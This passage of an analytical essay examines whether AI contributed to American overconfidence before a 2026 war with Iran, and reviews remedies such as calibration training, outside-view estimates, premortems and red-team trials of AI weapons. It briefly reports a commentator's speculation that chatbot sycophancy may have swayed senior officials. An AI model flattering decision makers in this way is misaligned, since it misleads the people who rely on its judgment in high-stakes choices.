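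AI may also have contributed indirectly to Trump's overconfidence about Iran by helping the raid that captured Maduro in Venezuela to succeed. The military used Claude in that operation, and its success may have made Trump overconfident. But nobody has shown that the raid would have failed without Claude, and according to accounts of Trump's thinking, he admired the soldiers rather than the software.

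### The claim that AI predicted collapse

A much more direct claim has circulated since March, that American planners had AI simulations predicting the collapse of Iran's government. It appears to come from *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?*, an article that the website House of Saud published about three weeks into the war under the byline of Mohammed Omar. According to the article, AI simulations "projected rapid regime collapse", and AI logistics models forecast that American forces would secure the strait in 12 hours. The passage names no simulation, official or document.

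Part of this is based on a true report. On the weekend of the attack, The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that American commanders in the Middle East used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and "simulating battle scenarios". It did not give the results of any simulation. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) noted on 3 March that the details of this use were not public. No evidence has appeared for the simulation results described in the House of Saud article.

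Those results also conflict with what American officials believed. The intelligence agencies thought collapse was unlikely. Cooper had said it would take weeks and months to deal with a closed strait, and Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who has run simulated wars with Iran, thinks reopening it would take at least one Army division on the Iranian coast. If a model did forecast 12 hours, the people who would have had to do the job apparently disagreed with that forecast.

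Collapse did come up in one published AI exercise. Ynet's *60% of IRGC commanders don't believe Iran will win, AI analysis shows* reports that a company called AskIt built artificial profiles of senior Revolutionary Guard commanders, and that 38.5 percent of the profiles predicted crisis and collapse. But the exercise seems to have taken place during the war, and it modelled what commanders believed rather than what would happen. Most of the profiles that predicted a crisis also predicted that Iran would emerge stronger.

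Marcus suspects in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* that AI was useful for operations but poor at strategy, and that sycophancy may have swayed senior officials. He calls this a "hot take" and bases it on a conversation he overheard and general doubts about the technology. A reader replied that just before the war, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had put the odds of installing a government acceptable to Trump at basically zero. Neither account is evidence of what advice reached the White House.

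The simulations remain secret, so they could have raised the planners' confidence, lowered it or made no difference. The known sources of optimism were human, namely Netanyahu's presentation and Trump's own reading of the June strikes and the Venezuela raid. Even if a secret forecast of collapse existed, it would not explain why Trump kept expecting Iran to give in so quickly, because he heard the CIA reject the collapse scenario the day after Netanyahu described it to him.

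## What can correct overconfidence before a war

Before the war with Iran, American officials had done much of what critics of overconfidence recommend. They had played war games, written an independent intelligence assessment and heard the vice president argue against attacking. The president still expected Iran to give in quickly. A remedy has to improve an estimate and then influence the person who decides, but researchers have mostly tested whether remedies improve estimates.

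### Training people to be less certain

The best-tested remedies are for overprecision. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman had a random subset of officials read a short text before taking his survey. The text said that earlier officials had been too certain, showed their calibration curve, and explained that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer. Officials spent an average of two minutes reading it. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read it. Greater caution accounted for 91 percent of the improvement.

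The readers still scored worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50 percent to every question. Each official took only one survey, right after reading the text, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted a month. If it fades quickly, agencies could repeat the warning each time they ask for an estimate.

The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence on how long the effects of training last. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and gave half of each group an hour of training before their first forecast. The training warned against overconfidence, gave volunteers feedback on a practice test, and taught them to ask how often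 similar events had happened.

| Group | Average confidence | Forecasts that were correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

In a forecasting tournament, training roughly halved overconfidence among volunteers who worked alone, mostly by making them less confident. The benefit lasted through a forecasting year of about nine months. In earlier studies, the effects of training faded and carried over poorly to other tasks. The tournament volunteers may have retained what they learned because they kept practising and saw their scores as questions closed. Leaders rarely get such regular feedback on their judgments about war.

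Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years. The researchers revised the training every year, so this does not show that one session would help for four years.

Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were too confident. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. Before and after the course, the analysts judged statements about which of two cities had more people. They also gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population. At first their ranges were too narrow, which showed overconfidence, and the course improved them. But they had been underconfident about the comparisons, and the course made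 this worse. It seems to have lowered their confidence generally without teaching them when they were likely to be right. Most took the second test within five days, and the study had no untrained group for comparison.

An organisation can also correct people's forecasts for overconfidence after they make them. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, built for a US government competition, that adjusted for overconfidence when it combined forecasts from people and statistical models. Such a correction depends on a record of past forecasts, and no president has made enough forecasts about wars to provide that record.

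The officials Friedman studied also tended to believe whatever statement he put to them, and general caution is a poor remedy for that. Friedman recommends weighing several possibilities at once. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, when the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that asking about both uses together could have helped. On the Good Judgment Project's website, forecasters had to give every possible outcome a probability, and the total had to be 100 percent. A cabinet could likewise ask for the odds of victory, stalemate and defeat, instead of only the odds of victory.

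### Starting from how similar plans fared

Planners who expect too much from a plan can take what psychologists call the outside view. They first ask how often similar plans have succeeded, and only then consider what is special about their own. In the Good Judgment Project, trained volunteers' forecasts were more accurate when they explained them by comparison with similar cases. The volunteers chose when to make these comparisons, so the method may not have caused all of the difference.

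Suppose a general staff thinks its plan to capture a port within two weeks has a 90 percent chance of success. Its historians find 20 comparable landings, of which 8 succeeded on time, so the estimate should start at 40 percent. The planners object that this landing will be a surprise. Six of the nine earlier surprise landings succeeded on time, which justifies raising the estimate to 67 percent. Nine cases are too few for a precise figure, but they give little support for an estimate of 90 percent.

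The staff then holds a premortem, in which everyone assumes that the plan has failed and suggests why. One officer says that the defenders might wreck the docks, which would ruin the operation. None of the earlier landings depended on docks, so the historical record doesn't include this risk. If the staff thinks it has a one in five chance of happening, the estimate falls to 53 percent. (If some of the earlier landings had failed for this reason, the staff would be counting the same danger twice.)

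Suppose capturing the port would decide the war, the enemy puts the attacker's chances at 53 percent, and each side would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. If the attacker puts its own chances at 90 percent, it will accept no less than 0.80 of the prize, but the enemy will concede no more than 0.63. Taking the outside view lowers the attacker's estimate to 67 percent and its minimum to 0.57, which is enough by itself to make a deal possible.

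Planners can also divide a plan into steps. If it has five steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of success, the whole plan has a 59 percent chance.

Friedman's quicker rule is to treat an outcome that seems likely as closer to 60 percent than to 90. This suits the quick judgments in his survey, but it would have made the Canadian intelligence forecasts worse, because those analysts were already too cautious. A leader who hears "90 percent" therefore needs to know how accurate the same staff's earlier estimates were, but most national security organisations don't systematically collect that information.

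### Critics whom a leader can ignore

There is less evidence for premortems and assigned critics than for training. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* recommends both because people find it easier to think of reasons why they are right than why they might be wrong. Kelly and Mandel tested a premortem only as part of the course, so its separate effect is unknown. They suspect that it may lower confidence even in people who were not overconfident. They add that few of the techniques that intelligence agencies teach for improving judgment have been rigorously tested.

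An assigned critic, or devil's advocate, has the job of arguing against a plan. The closest evidence on whether this helps comes from the Good Judgment Project's teams, whose members were encouraged to challenge one another and who forecast more accurately than people working alone. But these teams had no assigned critic, and their members never had to meet, so disagreeing may have been easier for them than for a colonel who has to keep working with the general he contradicts.

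Critics inside a government may fail to correct a leader's overconfidence. President Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, sincerely opposed the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, which failed. Carter grew frustrated with Vance and held the decisive meetings when he knew Vance would be away. Critics can also soften their objections for fear that the group will shun them. And a leader can listen politely to a devil's advocate who everybody knows is playing a part, then claim to have considered every objection.

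If Johnson and Tierney are right that people stop weighing their options evenly once they have decided, a premortem should come before the leader commits to war. Officials could make it harder to hold one just for show by first writing down their estimate and the findings that would make them change the plan. They should also choose past cases for comparison before looking up how those cases ended, or they may pick the ones that favor their plan.

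*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* suggests making such steps standard procedure before a crisis begins, because leaders in a crisis often feel they have no time for them. It also points out that autocrats, who value loyalty over competence in their advisers, need these steps most and are least likely to take them.

None of these training experiments tested heads of government, though some of the methods have reached their advisers. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) mentions a British government forecasting programme called Cosmic Bazaar and a RAND initiative that advises the US government. Better forecasts from advisers would not have been enough with Iran.

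### Testing AI against people who try to beat it

To learn how well a new AI system works, officials need a realistic trial against opponents who have the time and incentive to defeat it. Being more cautious won't give them this information. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recommends independent technical reviews and "red teams" (groups that look for a programme's weaknesses) early in development and throughout it.

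A realistic trial before a war could reveal much of the drop in the earlier drone example, from 95 drones destroyed to 30. One team would operate the system while another, with its own budget, modified the drones after each round. The developers could then update their software before the drone team made further changes. Officials would learn how much each change reduced the system's performance and how long the developers took to restore it. The size of the drop would matter most in a war that lasted two weeks, while the speed of the repairs would matter most if the war lasted two years.

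A system can do well in a trial and still be unreliable in war. One that fails 14 percent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. The red team may also be less inventive than the enemy, or not know about the enemy's secret weapons. A commander should therefore treat a good result as closer to the best case than to a forecast.

Under phased funding, a government releases money for a system in stages, as the system passes its tests. Lin recommends setting points at which officials must decide whether to continue, based on how mature the technology is. This limits how much they can waste on a system that doesn't work and gives them regular occasions to hear bad news. But a manager whose next payment depends on a test has a reason to make the test easy, so somebody else should design it. Lin supports these measures with reasoning and examples from past programmes,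 but does not measure whether they would make officials expect less of a weapon.

Whoever reports a success rate should also report the failure rate and the test conditions, so that the minister sees them too. Publishing these figures would let outside experts check them, but it would also show the enemy which drones to build. A government can get much of the benefit by circulating the figures internally, if the programme's managers can't edit them.

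### Showing a rival what a weapon can do

Governments could also correct each other's estimates by revealing secret capabilities. Suppose A has a secret AI jammer that gives it a 75 percent chance of winning a war, while B, unaware of it, thinks the chance is 50 percent. If war would cost each side the equivalent of 0.10 of the prize, A will accept no less than 0.65 of the prize and B will concede no more than 0.60. If A demonstrates the jammer and B can't counter it, B will concede up to 0.85, and they can settle.

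But B may learn enough from the demonstration to build a countermeasure that reduces A's chance of winning to 55 percent. The possible deals would then give A between 0.45 and 0.65. If they settled in the middle, A would get 0.55, less than the 0.65 it could expect from attacking while the jammer was secret. On these terms, A gains from the demonstration only if its chance of winning stays above 65 percent afterwards.

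A state can try to show a rival what its software can do without revealing the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their discoveries in cryptography. But software is hard to demonstrate convincingly, because the rival can't be sure that the test was genuine or that the state's army has the version that was tested.

As with the two generals, sharing information may do little to correct bias. If B overrates its chances because it thinks its soldiers are braver, seeing the jammer will not change that belief. B may also dismiss the demonstration as a trick. If A is the overconfident side, showing B its weapons does nothing to correct A's overconfidence, and a successful demonstration may increase it. A successful demonstration could also frighten B into a preventive war if it suggests that A's AI is improving quickly.

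### Whether doubt invites pressure

A serious objection to all of these remedies is that confidence can be useful. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that a confident leader can persuade undecided allies to join, and the larger coalition may make an enemy back down without a fight. Leaders who believe their own bluff also show fewer signs of doubt. According to Johnson, confidence may also help people persevere after setbacks. If only one government corrected its estimates, its rival might take advantage.

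In the bargaining example, suppose two equally strong sides each overrate their chances of winning by 8 points. They can settle on any share of the prize for A from 0.48 to 0.52, so A gets half if they meet in the middle. If A alone corrects its estimate and B finds out, A's minimum falls to 0.40. The middle of the range is then 0.46, so A gets 0.04 less of the prize.

If each side overrates itself by 12 points, however, no deal is acceptable to both. Correcting A alone makes deals between 0.40 and 0.48 possible. A settlement in the middle gives A 0.44, which is less than half but 0.04 more than A would get from war. The objection therefore applies to crises that would have ended peacefully anyway, but not to those in which overconfidence had left no room for a deal. A government will seldom know which kind of crisis it is in.

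A loses in the first case only if B learns that A has become less confident. A can try to avoid this by separating its public resolve from its private belief about its chances. Resolve is a willingness to fight and bear the losses, and it doesn't require good odds. A small state can sincerely promise to resist an invasion even if it expects to lose, and the promise may still deter an invader who would rather avoid the damage.

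Governments can say one thing and believe another for a while, as the Trump administration seems to have done when it predicted a quick end to the war with Iran.

But it is hard to keep public confidence separate from private doubts. Officials who hear their president promise victory may stop reporting doubts. Private doubts can also leak, as the accounts of the White House meetings on Iran did within weeks. A leader may come to believe his own promise. Even if he doesn't, the promise makes it more embarrassing to back down, so he may fight at odds that he privately thinks are poor.

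Officials who don't make the public speeches could write a confidential estimate of how the war would go, and the leader could read an updated version before each decision to escalate or negotiate. The estimate would still be useful after the fighting starts. Soldiers may fight better if they are confident of winning, but to decide when to accept terms, their government needs to know how the war is really going.
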